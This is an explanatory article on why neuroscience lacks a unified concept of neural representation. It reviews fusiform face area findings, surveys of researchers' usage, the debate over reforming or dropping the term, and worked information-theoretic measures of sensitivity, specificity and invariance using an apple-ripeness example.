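# Neural representation: why the concept has no unified framework, and how its competing measures work

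## What it means to say that brain activity represents something

A neural representation is a pattern of activity in a nervous system that stands for something else, such as a face, the tilt of a line or an animal's location. Neuroscientists use the idea to explain how sensory input leads to behavior. *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience* (Pohl, Walker and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual account, in which the brain turns sensory input into representations of features of the world, computes with them, and turns the results into movement. Most neuroscientists accept some version of this account, but they are much less sure which findings show that particular activity represents a particular thing.

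One example is the claim that the fusiform face area, a small region on the underside of the brain towards the back, represents faces. Kanwisher, McDermott and Chun (1997) named the area in *The fusiform face area* after scanning 15 people with functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks brain activity through changes in blood oxygen. In 12 of the 15, part of the fusiform gyrus was more active when they looked at faces than when they looked at assorted common objects. In further tests, the same region responded more to photographs of faces than of houses in five people, and more to faces than to hands in another five.

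"The area represents faces" can mean at least four things, and the evidence for them differs a good deal.

Saying that the area represents faces can mean simply that it responds to them, so that its activity differs when a face is in view. The 1997 experiment is enough to establish this.

Saying that the fusiform face area represents faces can mean that it responds to faces and to nothing else. Kanwisher and Yovel (2006), in *The fusiform face area*, describe an experiment in which people had to tell apart pairs of faces and pairs of houses, with the two tasks matched for difficulty. The area's response during the face task was about three times its response during the house task, so it still responded to houses. They suspect that this is because an fMRI measurement pools tissue on both sides of the area's boundary, and they note that in macaque monkeys, 97% of the visually responsive cells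 in a face-selective region responded selectively to faces. Human cells appeared less selective in *Single neuron responses underlying face recognition in the human midfusiform face-selective cortex* (Quian Quiroga, Boscaglia and colleagues, 2023), which reports recordings from five epilepsy patients who had electrodes in this part of the brain for medical reasons. Of the 43 units (single neurons, or small groups that the electrode could not separate) that responded to the pictures, 19 responded only to faces, 7 only to places and 17 to both. The electrodes sat at varying distances from the peak of the face response, so they may have missed a more selective core.

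Saying that the area represents faces can mean that it responds to a face from any angle. The relevant evidence depends on whether the question is "is there a face?" or "whose face is it?". Kanwisher and Yovel report that the area responds about equally to front views and profiles, which bears on the first question. For the second, researchers use the fact that a region's response drops when the same thing appears twice. If the response also drops for two different pictures of one person, the region does not distinguish between them. In most such experiments, the response still dropped when the picture's size or position changed, but not when the viewpoint or lighting changed.

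Finally, it can mean that the brain uses the area's activity to recognise faces. Recording alone cannot settle this, because activity can accompany recognition without contributing to it. Damage very close to the area can leave people unable to recognise faces. *Cortical face processing systems* (Yovel, Duchaine and Freiwald, 2024) describes a patient who saw faces as badly distorted, but objects as only subtly different, when researchers passed current into face-selective parts of the right fusiform gyrus. The review also warns against assuming that the brain uses an area's response to recognise whatever evokes it. A neighbouring face area responds substantially to objects and bodies too, yet disrupting it with magnetic pulses impaired only people's discrimination of faces, not of objects or bodies.

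### Spikes, populations and voxels

Neurons signal mostly by spikes, brief electrical pulses that travel along the cell's fibre. One spike from a given neuron looks much like the next, so a researcher recording with a fine electrode gets a list of spike times, often reduced to a rate such as 12 spikes per second. Recording many neurons at once gives a list of rates, one per neuron, which researchers treat as a single population response. Two stimuli can produce the same average rate across a population but clearly different lists.

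fMRI is much coarser. It divides the brain into small boxes called voxels and gives one number for each, following the blood supply with a lag of seconds. Kanwisher and Yovel give 3 × 3 × 4 millimetres as a standard voxel size, or 36 cubic millimetres of tissue, which holds a vast number of neurons. The size matters for what one concludes. At standard resolution the fusiform face area seemed to respond strongly to headless bodies. With voxels of about 4 cubic millimetres the response split into two adjacent regions, one selective for faces and the other for bodies.

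A voxel's value can also leave unclear how the neurons inside it behave. A larger response to faces might mean that each neuron fires more for faces, or that more neurons respond to them. Quian Quiroga and colleagues found that more neurons responded to faces. Of their 78 recorded units, 36 responded to faces and 24 to places, and the responses to each were about equally strong.

fMRI and single-neuron recordings agree in direction, at least in the two patients studied by Laurent, Jacques and colleagues (2025) in *A tight relationship between BOLD fMRI activation/deactivation and increase/decrease in single neuron*. The patients saw six images a second, and every fifth image was a face, so any activity that rose and fell 1.2 times a second had to be a reaction to faces in particular. One patient's electrodes were in a region where the fMRI signal goes up for faces, and 40 of the 45 face-selective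 neurons recorded there fired more to faces. The other patient's electrodes were in a neighbouring region where the signal goes down, and 95 of the 99 face-selective neurons there fired less.

### The apple experiment

Pohl and colleagues explain the logic of such studies with an imaginary experiment. A participant looks at apples while a researcher records brain activity, and chooses whether to eat them. The researcher suspects that some of the activity represents how ripe the apple is. Four letters cover the set-up:

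- *s* is the feature of interest, the property that the activity supposedly represents. Here it is ripeness.
- *r* is the neural response: one neuron's firing, a population's, or a pattern across voxels.
- *n* stands for other features that vary alongside *s* and might explain the response instead, such as the apple's colour, its age or the colour of its packaging.
- *b* is behaviour, in this case eating the apple or leaving it.

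Most of the trouble comes from *n*. Suppose the apples come from a variety that is red when ripe and green when not. A neuron that responds to red will respond to ripe apples, and the researcher will mistake it for a ripeness neuron. Testing a variety that can be ripe and still green would reveal the mistake. The neuron would respond the same way to ripe and unripe apples of one colour, but differently to red and green apples that are both ripe.

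The red apple problem also arises in face research. *Face cells* are neurons that respond more to faces than to other objects, and some also respond to things that merely look like faces. *Face cells encode object parts more than facial configuration of illusory faces* attributes much of that response to ordinary features, such as the roundness of an egg yolk or the dark holes in a leather belt, which have their effect even without a face-like arrangement. Practice is another candidate for *n*. People spend their lives telling faces apart, so the fusiform face area might respond to whatever they are expert at. Kanwisher and Yovel reject this, partly because laboratory training on new kinds of objects that did not resemble faces or bodies did not significantly increase the area's response to them, but *Is increased activation in the fusiform face area to Greebles* (Greebles are invented creatures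 used in such training) treats the dispute as still open.

A similar problem arises with behaviour. Activity may spill over from *r* into a region that has no part in judging ripeness, or a region may track the participant's own actions. In both cases, the region's activity would rise and fall with ripeness, but the participant's brain would not use it to make the choice.

### Information in bits

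Information theory, which Claude Shannon published in 1948 for the engineering of communication systems, provides a common unit for how strongly *r* depends on *s*. It starts from *entropy*, the uncertainty about a variable:

H(x) = −Σ p(xᵢ) log₂ p(xᵢ)

The sum runs over the values the variable can take, each with probability p. A fair coin has two values, each with probability ½, so the formula gives 1 bit. A coin with two heads gives 0 bits because the outcome is certain. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten gives 0.47 bits.

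Now let a fair coin choose the apples, heads for ripe and tails for unripe, so that H(s) is 1 bit. A neuron fires for three out of every four ripe apples and for one out of every four unripe ones. Anyone who sees it fire should put the chance of a ripe apple at ¾, and anyone who sees it stay silent should put it at ¼. Either way the remaining uncertainty is that of a coin weighted three to one, which is 0.81 bits. This is the *conditional entropy*, H(s|r): the average uncertainty about *s* once *r* is known. *Mutual information* is the amount by which the uncertainty fell:

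I(s;r) = H(s) − H(s|r) = 1 − 0.81 = 0.19 bits

A neuron that fired for every ripe apple and no others would score 1 bit, and one whose firing was unrelated to ripeness would score 0. Someone who guessed ripeness from the firing of the neuron in the middle case would be right 75% of the time, but that firing supplies less than a fifth of the information needed to be certain.

Two properties of mutual information limit what it can show about representation. First, it is symmetric, so the apple's ripeness carries as much information about the neuron as the neuron does about ripeness. Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) point out in *Use and usability* that if carrying information were all there was to representing, causes would represent their effects just as effects represent their causes. Second, mutual information cannot distinguish between features that always occur together. If all the ripe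 apples are red and all the unripe ones green, the neuron carries the same 0.19 bits about colour as it does about ripeness.

### One finding in several words

Papers on the brain usually use other words besides "represents". A paper could describe the apple neuron in any of these ways based on the same data, although the last two descriptions would normally require further evidence.

| Description | What the wording usually implies |
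|---|---|
| The neuron is *tuned* to ripeness | The response changes in a regular way as the feature changes |
| It is *selective* for ripe apples | The response to one category differs from the response to others |
| It *encodes* ripeness | The response depends on the feature |
| It *carries information* about ripeness | Mutual information is above zero |
| It makes ripeness *explicit* | A simple readout, usually a weighted sum of the responses, recovers the feature |
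| Its firing is part of the *code* for ripeness | A rule links feature to response, and in stricter usage other neurons act on the result |

Descriptions of the fusiform face area vary in the same way. Kanwisher and colleagues concluded in 1997 that it is "selectively involved in the perception of faces". *Predicting Performances on Processing and Memorizing East Asian Faces from Brain Activities* describes it as "specifically tuned to the processing of faces". Zhang, Li and colleagues (2012) write of information "encoded" there in *The Fusiform Face Area Is Engaged in Holistic, Not Parts-Based, Representation*, and Pohl and colleagues' opening example is the claim that the area "represents" faces.

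Some of these words mislead even when papers define them. Laurent and colleagues call a neuron "face-selective" whether faces increase or reduce its firing, though the term suggests only an increase. "Explicit" marks a real difference in the form information takes. Baker and colleagues note that signals leaving the eye already contain information about which object is in view, but that it needs a lot more processing before a weighted sum could pick it out. The Transmitter's *What are we talking about?*, an essay by neuroscientists, philosophers and others, gives meanings of "representation" ranging from a simple correlation with a stimulus to a model of the world that works offline.

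Philosophers call what a representation is about its *content*, and they have rival theories of what determines it. They use *misrepresentation* for cases where a representation is wrong about its target, as when someone mistakes a shadow for a dog.

### Where the usage came from

Much of this way of talking grew out of recordings from single cells. In 1959 David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel described the receptive fields of neurons in the cat's visual cortex. A cell's receptive field is the part of the visual scene, and the arrangement of light and dark within it, that changes the cell's firing. They started with a response and looked for the feature that produced it. Many cells in the primary visual cortex (V1) respond to a bright patch beside a dark one at a particular tilt, and textbooks came to call them edge detectors. Baker and colleagues observe that such a cell could equally be said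 to represent an edge in the image, the boundary between two objects or a fragment of texture. Researchers later extended this style of description beyond simple visual features to place cells, neurons in the hippocampus that fire when an animal is at a particular location.

Pohl and colleagues cite Perkel and Bullock's *Neural Coding* (1968) as an early application of information theory to the nervous system. *Neural Coding* does define neural coding as "the representation and transformation of information in the nervous system", but a footnote explains that "information" has its everyday meaning there and need not be measurable in bits. Perkel and Bullock also quote at length a warning that Shannon's concepts are at best metaphors when applied to neurons. They borrowed from Shannon the practice of listing a communication system's parts. For them, a neural code needs a referent (the thing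 represented, roughly *s*), a transformation of the referent into a signal, transmission of that signal, and interpretation by the neurons that receive it.

The last requirement is hard to meet. Perkel and Bullock called a coding scheme only a candidate until someone had shown that the organism uses it, and most of the examples at the meeting remained candidates. One came from the locust, whose nervous system carries an accurate signal of wing position within each beat that the insect apparently doesn't use.

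Later writers have often used "code" more loosely. *Rapid concerted switching of the neural code in the inferotemporal cortex* (2026) reports that face cells in macaques change their code about 100 milliseconds after a picture appears. "Code" there means the combination of image features that drives a cell's firing. An experimenter can work out that combination without knowing what other neurons do with the signal.

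David Marr's 1982 work on vision gave representations a place in a larger theory. Marr described seeing as a series of steps, each turning one representation into another, from local properties of the retinal image to the shapes by which people recognise objects. Perkel and Bullock had offered representing and transforming information as a working definition of coding. *Neural Representation and the Cortical Code* (deCharms and Zador, 2000) described it as the main function of the central nervous system.

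## What surveys show about the word, and what critics propose

Researchers could use several words for one finding and still share an idea of what representation is. Two surveys and an informal conference poll provide the evidence on whether they do.

### Asking authors for a definition

Vilarroya (2017), in *Neural Representation. A Survey-Based Analysis of the Notion*, emailed 266 authors in place-cell research and multivariate pattern analysis (MVPA), two fields that rely on the word. MVPA trains a statistical classifier to tell, from the pattern of activity across fMRI voxels, what a person is seeing or doing. All the authors had published between 2010 and 2015 and had used "represent" to mean standing for something in the world. The email asked for an intuitive definition of representation, whether and how one could measure it, and whether to look for it in cells, local populations or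 networks. Of those emailed, 102 answered, 14 declined and 150 did not reply.

Almost every author who replied gave a different definition. All but one agreed that representation involves something neural and something in the environment, but they described the link between the two differently. Some used neutral verbs such as "point". Others wrote that neural activity carries information about a feature of the environment, or encodes it. Still others used "map" or "mirror", which suggest that the activity resembles the feature in structure. Vilarroya warns against reading a whole theory into each verb.

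The surveyed authors accepted almost any measure of correlation, at any scale from single cells to the entire brain. The survey email may have encouraged this a little, since it gave "mutual information" and "reliable correlations" as examples. These were included after colleagues in a pilot had not understood the question.

Vilarroya combined the replies with the research literature to produce a minimal definition, on which a neural representation is a pattern of activity that stands for an environmental feature in the brain's internal workings. Seven conditions go with it:

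- The activity must follow some rule that relates its parts, such as spike rates, to features of the world.
- It must be able to do its job when the feature is absent, as in memory or planning.
- The measurement must be a sound guide to the underlying neural activity.
- The feature must be measurable.
- An observer must be able to identify the feature without consulting the neural response. Otherwise nobody could say that an animal had taken a fox for a rabbit.
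- The feature must matter to the organism.
- The correlation between activity and feature must hold up across occasions and methods.

The requirement that the feature matter to the animal is meant to exclude accidental matches. Suppose a neuron fires for everything that weighs less than 125 grams and for nothing else. The correlation is perfect, but unless that weight makes a difference to the animal, the experimenter has probably picked the wrong feature.

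The respondents did not vote on these conditions, which are stricter than what they said about measurement. A correlation alone cannot show that a feature matters to the animal, or that the activity would serve the same function if the feature were absent. The definition also relies on the phrase "stands for", which is hardly clearer than "represents".

### Asking researchers to describe a result

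People's definitions of a word can differ from how they use it. Favela and Machery (2023), in *Investigating the concept of representation in the neural and psychological sciences*, therefore described imaginary experiments and asked researchers which words fitted the results. They sent 14,338 emails, though university servers blocked many of them, and also advertised the survey online. Of the 736 people who completed it, 177 neuroscientists, 159 psychologists and 184 philosophers remained after exclusions.

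The participants read about recordings from the fusiform face area while people looked at faces and other things. They then rated six descriptions of the brain's response on a scale from 1 (strongly agree) to 7 (strongly disagree). Three described the activity as standing for something (the response *represents*, *is about* or *identifies* the stimulus), two were causal (*responds to* and *processes*), and the sixth was *carries information about*.

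In Favela and Machery's surveys, neuroscientists and psychologists readily said that the brain responded to, processed and carried information about what people saw. For "represents", their average answer was close to "neither agree nor disagree", and their average answers for "is about" and "identifies" were similar. The choice of description accounted for 19% to 23% of the variation in ratings in the first three studies, far more than anything else the researchers varied. Yet the great majority of the same people answered yes when asked whether cognition involves representations.

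Individual answers clustered around the average, near the middle of the scale, instead of splitting between strong agreement and strong disagreement. The three disciplines also differed only slightly. The survey therefore found more uncertainty than disagreement.

Each of the four studies tested something that might matter to whether activity counts as a representation.

Some participants read that an electrode had recorded a single neuron, and others read that fMRI had recorded the whole area. This difference explained at most 0.1% of the variation in ratings and was not statistically significant (p = 0.06; Favela and Machery's threshold was 0.005). The participants seemed to have no fixed idea of the scale at which representations occur.

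*Specificity.* Some participants read that the area responded only to faces, and others that it also responded to houses. People agreed more with the six descriptions as a whole when it responded only to faces, and this difference accounted for 3% of the variation. For "represents" alone, the difference was significant among psychologists but not among neuroscientists (p = 0.059). The paper gives effect sizes of d = 0.3 for psychologists and 0.1 for neuroscientists, where d is the gap between two group averages in standard deviations. These look too small, because the paper's test statistics and group sizes imply about 0.9 and 0.3. So exclusive responses probably matter a good deal to psychologists, and the result for neuroscientists is better read as unclear than as no effect.

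To test the role of function, the study told some participants only that the area's activity correlated with faces, and told others that the area was also part of a wider network. The added information accounted for 0.2% of the variation in ratings across the six descriptions (p = 0.009) and had no detectable effect on ratings of "represents". Even the 0.2% is doubtful, because the published figures suggest that the analysis treated each person's six ratings as if they came from six different people, which makes small differences between groups look more reliable than they are. Baker, in *Commentary on Favela and Machery*, points out that the study tested whether the area has effects on a larger system, which is a weaker idea of function than having a purpose that evolution or learning gave it. People who require such a purpose might not have changed their ratings after seeing a diagram of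 a network.

Most philosophers hold that nothing counts as a representation unless it can misrepresent. All participants read about a brain area that responds to faces and, on one occasion, responded to a house. Neuroscientists and psychologists tended to deny that the brain had made a mistake, while philosophers were less reluctant to say it had. Discipline accounted for 2% of the variation in answers. Favela and Machery conclude that the scientists' concept may not separate representations from natural signs, such as smoke from a fire, which cannot misrepresent.

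This last conclusion is the weakest of the four. One reader suggested that scientists might want to know more before saying the brain had made a mistake. The reply to comments on Favela and Machery (2024), *Precis of "Investigating the Concept of Representation"*, conceded that the data could not exclude this, but added that the area's role in face processing is well known. However, the real fusiform face area also responds to houses, though more weakly, so a neuroscientist who knows this has a good reason not to call one such response an error.

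The answers at the midpoint have a similar problem. Someone with strict, clear standards would also choose "neither agree nor disagree" if the scenario left out what they needed to know. For example, none of the scenarios reported what happened when someone stimulated or damaged the area. But the network diagram supplied some of the missing information, and it did not change respondents' answers on "represents", which gives some support to Favela and Machery's reading.

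### A poll at a poster

Baker and colleagues polled visitors to their poster at the 2024 Cognitive Computational Neuroscience conference. They first explained that one can treat representations as activity that carries information, as information the system could use, or as activity the system does use. Each visitor then put a sticker on a grid, with one axis for how they think about representations and the other for how they use the term in their publications. The stickers were spread out, and nobody reported using the term in a more demanding sense in their publications than in their own thinking.

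The poll is very weak evidence. The visitors had chosen to stop at a poster about representation and had just heard the presenters explain the categories. We would also expect this pattern from people who consider themselves careful, since it is easier to believe that the brain uses some activity than to prove it to a reviewer. At most, the poll suggests that some researchers have a stricter idea of representation in mind than their published experiments test.

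### Reform the word, drop it or live with it

Favela and Machery argued in 2023 that an imprecise concept of representation leads to disputes that nobody can settle. In one of their examples, motor and perceptual areas become active when people think about the meaning of a word. Some researchers consider this activity part of the concept the word expresses, and others consider it incidental. A better definition of representation would help with only part of this dispute. Researchers can study whether the activity contributes to understanding by disrupting it, however they define representation. But they need a definition to decide whether activity that does contribute counts as part of the concept for that reason.

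The 2023 paper proposed two remedies without choosing between them. Reform would mean specifying what makes something a representation, including how it depends on its target and how the brain uses it. Elimination would mean describing the brain in causal and informational terms, which the participants already preferred. By the following year, Favela and Machery doubted that either would work, because scientists pay little attention to philosophers' definitions and the word is too widespread to remove. They added a third option of accepting the imprecision. Biologists, for example, have never agreed on one meaning of "gene", and the loose meaning may help molecular and behavioural biologists talk to each other.

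The three options came up again in a podcast discussion, Middlebrooks (2025), *What do neuroscientists mean when they use the term 'representation'?* Favela still leaned towards elimination. Machery had become sceptical of reform because users soon ignore or change a reformer's proposed meaning. The philosopher Rosa Cao suggested temperature as a counterexample, since the scientists who used the concept made it precise themselves. Machery accepted the example but noted that the process took centuries.

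In *Where did real representations go?*, the neuroscientist Krakauer objects to tolerating different uses of the word, calling this "a sad fate" for such an important concept. Krakauer argued in the podcast that people plainly have mental representations, which diseases such as Alzheimer's take away. Neuroscientists also use "representation" for correlations between neurons and stimuli. In Krakauer's view, these correlations explain nothing about what the patient loses, but the shared word makes it look as though they do. Cao largely agreed about the danger but would let each subfield keep its usage, as long as nobody treats one meaning as the other.

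The comparison with "gene" supports tolerance only if a loose meaning helps people cooperate more than it misleads them, and nobody in the exchange measured either effect. Cao's example of the harm is that philosophers read that the brain contains neural representations and conclude that science has confirmed that representations in the richer, psychological sense exist. In a commentary, Baker prefers reform for a related reason. Keeping the word for cases where there is evidence of more than a causal role would let readers infer something definite from it.

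### Whether a concept has to sort things

A different reply, Richmond's (2023) *Commentary: Investigating the concept of representation in the neural and psychological sciences*, questions whether the survey supports the remedies. Richmond accepts that scientists cannot confidently sort brain activity into representations and everything else, but argues that this would show the concept needs reform or elimination only if its purpose were sorting or depended on sorting. Engineers, for example, use fluid mechanics to model traffic, and asking them whether traffic is a fluid would not show how useful the model is. Richmond suggests asking instead what researchers can do with the concept. Psychologists have already studied the concept of function this way, by testing which predictions people make after hearing a functional description of something.

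Richmond, in *What Is a Theory of Neural Representation For?*, proposes that the concept of representation lets scientists use the structure of one domain as a model of another. Someone who found an unfamiliar computer on a beach would probably treat some of its electrical states as 1s and others as 0s, then look for circuits that behave like logical operations. This would help them work out which state causes which without a theory of what makes a voltage represent a number.

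The traffic example is weaker than it looks. Neuroscientists argue about whether the fusiform face area represents faces or some wider category, and they treat this as a question with an answer, whereas traffic engineers do not argue about whether traffic is really a fluid. Richmond's other example fits such disputes better. Scholars of the Antikythera mechanism, an ancient Greek device for calculating the positions of the sun and moon, have disagreed about what one of its parts represents. In practice, they are disagreeing about which astronomical relationship best models the part's motion, and they can settle that by studying the device. Arguments about the face area could work the same way.

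Error is harder to account for. If the area responds to a house, one could say that it misrepresented the house as a face, or that "faces" was a poor model of the area's activity. Choosing between these requires an account of what the area is supposed to do, which a good fit between model and activity does not supply. In the commentary, Richmond claims only that the survey leaves open whether the concept is worth keeping.

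### Whether the ambiguity has to wait for the science

Elber-Dorozko and Gouvêa argue in *Ambiguity in the Concept of Representation* that nobody can make the concept precise yet. The concept is meant to help explain how nervous systems produce abilities such as perception and memory. Scientists do not yet know whether that explanation will depend on single neurons, on how activity changes over time, or on properties of whole networks. They also do not know which features of the environment will matter, so a strict definition now could rule out the right explanation.

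Elber-Dorozko and Gouvêa use the retina to illustrate the link to explanation. If you press on your closed eye, you see spots of light, because retinal neurons respond to pressure as well as to light. Scientists still say these neurons represent light, not pressure, because the neurons' response to light is what helps explain vision.

A reader commenting below the article objects that more data cannot settle the matter, since no number of correlations between firing rates and stimuli will establish what the firing means. The commenter calls "neural representation" a category error because it brings meaning into a description of physical causes, and asks how scientists would recognise success when they have not specified what it would be.

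The retina shows where this objection goes too far. Correlation cannot settle whether retinal neurons represent light or pressure, because they respond to both. But researchers have other evidence, including what the rest of the visual system does with the signal and how it affects behaviour. Still, no experiment can establish that a neuron's function determines what it represents. That is a theory of content, and people have to argue for it on other grounds. Once a theory is in place, data can narrow down what a response represents.

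Elber-Dorozko and Gouvêa's argument gives neuroscience as a whole a reason to keep several meanings of the word, but it doesn't justify leaving the meaning unstated in a single paper. An author can write "by *represents* I mean that a classifier can recover the feature" without knowing how the brain works. Elber-Dorozko and Gouvêa themselves reject uses of the word that serve only social or professional gain.

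### The quarrel with "code"

In *Neural coding: the bureaucratic model of the brain*, Brette (2019) replies to commentators on an earlier article that criticised the coding metaphor. Brette thinks the problem starts with the idea that neurons encode the world, and mainly objects that the metaphor confuses the experimenter's point of view with the animal's. An experimenter chooses a stimulus, records the spikes and works out how the two are related, so to the experimenter the spikes are a signal about a known stimulus. The animal has no separate access to the stimulus to compare with its spikes, so it cannot decode them as the experimenter does.

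Brette's best example is that some heart cells fire spikes faster when an animal runs faster. An experimenter could estimate running speed from these cells, yet it seems odd to say that the heart encodes running speed. Two commentators, Schultz and Gava, replied that this would not be a "reasonable coding analysis". Brette answers that they have not explained what makes an analysis reasonable, which is the point in dispute. On the loosest usage that Baker and colleagues describe, a person's heart rate does represent how excited they are. Anyone who finds that usage too loose needs a condition beyond correlation.

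The paper also takes up an argument by Mirski and Bickhard, two other commentators, that a code is useful only to a reader who knows what its signals stand for. If some part of the brain reads the code, that part must already represent both the signals and their meanings. Those representations need explaining in turn, so the explanation never ends.

This argument works against a reader that has to understand the code. It has less force if the "reader" is just a later stage of processing that responds to the signal in a way that suits the situation. Baker and colleagues define the user of a representation in roughly this way, as whatever process receives the activity and performs the task. This definition stops the regress, but "decoding" then means little more than producing a suitable effect. Brette's own view is similar. He keeps the idea of representation but looks for it in processes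 instead of stored messages.

Brette accepts the metaphor where there is something like a communication problem. The optic nerve is a bottleneck between the eye and the brain, so it makes sense to ask how efficiently it carries signals. It is less clear that a category such as "tree" exists in the world to be transmitted, since the mind may construct it. Another commentator, Garson, defended the metaphor by arguing that it led the physiologist Edgar Adrian, in the early twentieth century, to ask how spike rates change with the strength of a stimulus. Brette replies that scientists study how air pressure relates to rain without calling it a code. This shows that Adrian could have asked his question in other terms, but the metaphor may still have helped him.

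### Why usage stays divided

Part of the division comes from what researchers want to explain. According to The Transmitter's essay, cognitive scientists posit representations as the basis of thought, while neuroscientists use the word to report that they can detect behaviourally relevant information in neurons. In a comment on Favela and Machery's summary, Inman Harvey noted that this affects even the survey's simplest question, "Does cognition involve representations?" Two people can both answer yes when one means that representations explain cognition and the other means that a theory of cognition has to explain representations.

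Usage also varies with researchers' methods. In Vilarroya's two fields, place-cell researchers usually use "information" to mean a statistical dependence between firing and stimulus, while MVPA researchers usually use it to mean what the activity is about, such as a rabbit or a banana. Middlebrooks, the podcast's host, mentioned neuroscientists who use "representation" to mean only the shape of the activity they have recorded. Favela and Machery had too few participants to compare subfields, so nobody knows how much of the uncertainty they found comes from such differences.

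Krakauer suggested in the podcast that the topic of an experiment also affects the wording. Physiologists who study the stretch reflex seldom write that a muscle sensor represents the muscle's position, but researchers who find the same kind of correlation in the prefrontal cortex during a cognitive task call it a representation. Machery pointed out that counting words in published papers could test this.

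The word "representation" also combines a causal claim with a semantic one. Sprevak and Fallon observe in *Intro to the Symposium* that people learn what representation is from language, maps and diagrams. These are about things and can be wrong about them. So a researcher who writes that a neuron represents a face claims that faces affect its firing and suggests that its firing is about faces. The philosopher Frances Egan argued in the podcast that the semantic claim is what makes the word attractive. Neuroscientists want to explain successes, such as picking up a coffee cup without knocking it over, and describing a brain state as accurate or inaccurate connects the physical process to the success. Egan thinks they still have only causes and correlations in mind. Machery disagreed because the survey's participants accepted "responds to" but hesitated over "represents", and they would have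 had no reason to hesitate if the two meant the same to them.

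## Measuring how a response depends on a feature: sensitivity, specificity and invariance

Researchers who disagree about the word "represents" can still measure how closely a response varies with a feature. Pohl and colleagues define three quantities for this, using entropy and mutual information. As in the apple experiment, *s* is the feature of interest, *r* is the response and *n* stands for other features.

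*Sensitivity* is the share of the feature's variability that the response captures:

sensitivity = I(s;r) / H(s)

The division is needed because how much a given number of bits reveals about a feature depends on how many bits it takes to specify that feature. One bit fully specifies a feature with two equally likely values, but it is only a third of the information needed to specify one with eight equally likely values. At a sensitivity of 1, someone could infer the feature from the response without error. Real representations often have a sensitivity well below 1. For example, people who know little about trees mistake many species for beeches, so the activity that represents species in their brains has low sensitivity to species. That activity may still be more sensitive to species than to any other feature.

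*Specificity* is the share of the response's variability that the feature explains:

specificity = I(s;r) / H(r)

Low specificity means that something besides *s* changes the response. This could be another feature, random noise or a state such as arousal, and you can't tell which from the specificity value alone. Sensitivity and specificity have different meanings in medical testing, where sensitivity is the share of ill people who test positive and specificity is the share of healthy people who test negative.

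*Invariance* to another feature means that the response does not depend on that feature once *s* is fixed:

invariance = 1 − I(n;r|s) / H(r|s)

H(r|s) is the variability left in the response when *s* is known, and I(n;r|s) is the part of it that *n* explains. Invariance is 1 if *n* explains none of this variability and 0 if it explains all of it. A response can be invariant to colour and still be stronger on average for red apples, because red apples are more often ripe. The difference just has to disappear among equally ripe apples.

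Sensitivity and specificity also have *conditional* forms, which hold the other feature fixed:

conditional sensitivity = I(s;r|n) / H(s|n)

conditional specificity = I(s;r|n) / H(r|n)

Suppose *s* is an apple's ripeness and *n* is its colour. Knowing the colour leaves some uncertainty about ripeness, and conditional sensitivity is the share of that remaining uncertainty that the response removes.

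### Three cells and a hundred apples

Suppose that of a hundred apples, 45 are ripe and red, 5 are ripe and green, 5 are unripe and red, and 45 are unripe and green. Half are ripe, so the uncertainty about ripeness, H(s), is 1 bit. Someone who knows an apple's colour can guess its ripeness correctly 90% of the time, so the remaining uncertainty, H(s|n), is 0.47 bits.

The first cell follows only colour, firing for every red apple and for no green one. Its firing supplies exactly what colour supplies about ripeness:

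I(s;r) = 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits

Half the apples are red, so H(r) is 1 bit, and sensitivity and specificity are both 0.53. Under the medical definitions of those terms, the same cell would score 90% on both as a test for ripeness. Among ripe apples, the cell fires for 90%, so H(r|s) is 0.47 bits. Colour explains all of that uncertainty, so invariance is 1 − 0.47/0.47 = 0. The cell fires for every red apple, ripe or not, and never for a green one, so its conditional sensitivity is 0/0.47 = 0.

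The second cell follows ripeness but is noisy. It fires two or three spikes for a ripe apple and none or one for an unripe apple, with the count in each case chosen by a coin flip. The four counts are equally likely, so H(r) is 2 bits. Ripeness can always be read from the count, so I(s;r) is 1 bit. Sensitivity is therefore 1/1 = 1 and specificity is 1/2 = 0.5. Once ripeness is known, 1 bit of variability remains, all of it from the coin flip and none from colour, so invariance is 1 − 0/1 = 1. Once colour is known, 0.47 bits of uncertainty about ripeness remain, and the count removes all of it, so conditional sensitivity is 0.47/0.47 = 1.

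The third cell computes *XOR* ("exclusive or"), so it fires when an apple is ripe or red but not both. It fires for 5 of the 50 ripe apples and 5 of the 50 unripe ones, so its firing alone reveals nothing about ripeness, and sensitivity is 0. But among red apples it fires only for the unripe ones, and among green apples only for the ripe ones. Someone who knows an apple's colour and whether the cell fired can therefore work out ripeness with certainty, and conditional sensitivity is 0.47/0.47 = 1. Invariance is 0, because once ripeness is known, colour determines whether the cell fires.

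| | Colour cell | Noisy ripeness cell | XOR cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity to ripeness | 0.53 | 1 | 0 |
| Specificity to ripeness | 0.53 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Invariance to colour | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Conditional sensitivity | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Conditional specificity | 0/0 | 0.32 | 1 |

The ripeness cell scores highest of the three only on sensitivity and invariance. The colour cell scores slightly higher on specificity, and the XOR cell ties with the ripeness cell on conditional sensitivity.

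### Cells that respond to more than one feature

Neuroscientists call a response to several features *mixed selectivity*, and the XOR cell is an extreme case. Pohl and colleagues argue that such a cell represents neither *s* nor *n*, because it is neither sensitive nor invariant to either feature. But its sensitivity and specificity are both 1 for the XOR of the two, which in the orchard is the property of having a misleading colour.

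They suggest looking for combinations wherever conditional sensitivity or specificity is higher than the unconditional kind, but this does not show which combination is involved. Suppose a cell adds two features, firing one spike if an apple is ripe and one more if it is red. Ripeness is uncertain only when the cell fires exactly once, which happens for 10 apples in 100, so its sensitivity is 0.9 and its conditional sensitivity is 1. Sensitivity rises here even though the cell does not compute XOR. Partial information decomposition, an extension of information theory, is meant to separate what each feature contributes from what only the combination does.

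Invariance also depends on how one describes the response. If colour replaces the coin flip in the noisy ripeness cell, so that a ripe apple produces three spikes if it is red and two if it is green, sensitivity is still 1 but invariance to colour drops from 1 to 0. Yet a later neuron that reacted only to counts of two or more would respond to ripeness alone. Pohl and colleagues allow for this by replacing *r* with f(r), a reduced version of the response that keeps only the relevant aspect. Their example is the primary visual cortex, where overall activity depends on an image's contrast, but the activity of each neuron relative to its own preferred tilt indicates the tilt of a line at any contrast.

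Reducing the response can also raise specificity. Recording only whether the original noisy cell fired at least two spikes removes the coin flip and raises specificity from 0.5 to 1. Pohl and colleagues write that the reduced response *f(r)* will be more specific than *r*, but this holds only if the reduction keeps the information about *s*. For example, recording only whether the cell fired three spikes keeps 0.31 bits of that information, while H(*f(r)*) is 0.81 bits, so specificity falls to 0.38. A reduction should also correspond to something the brain does with the response, and showing this requires causal evidence.

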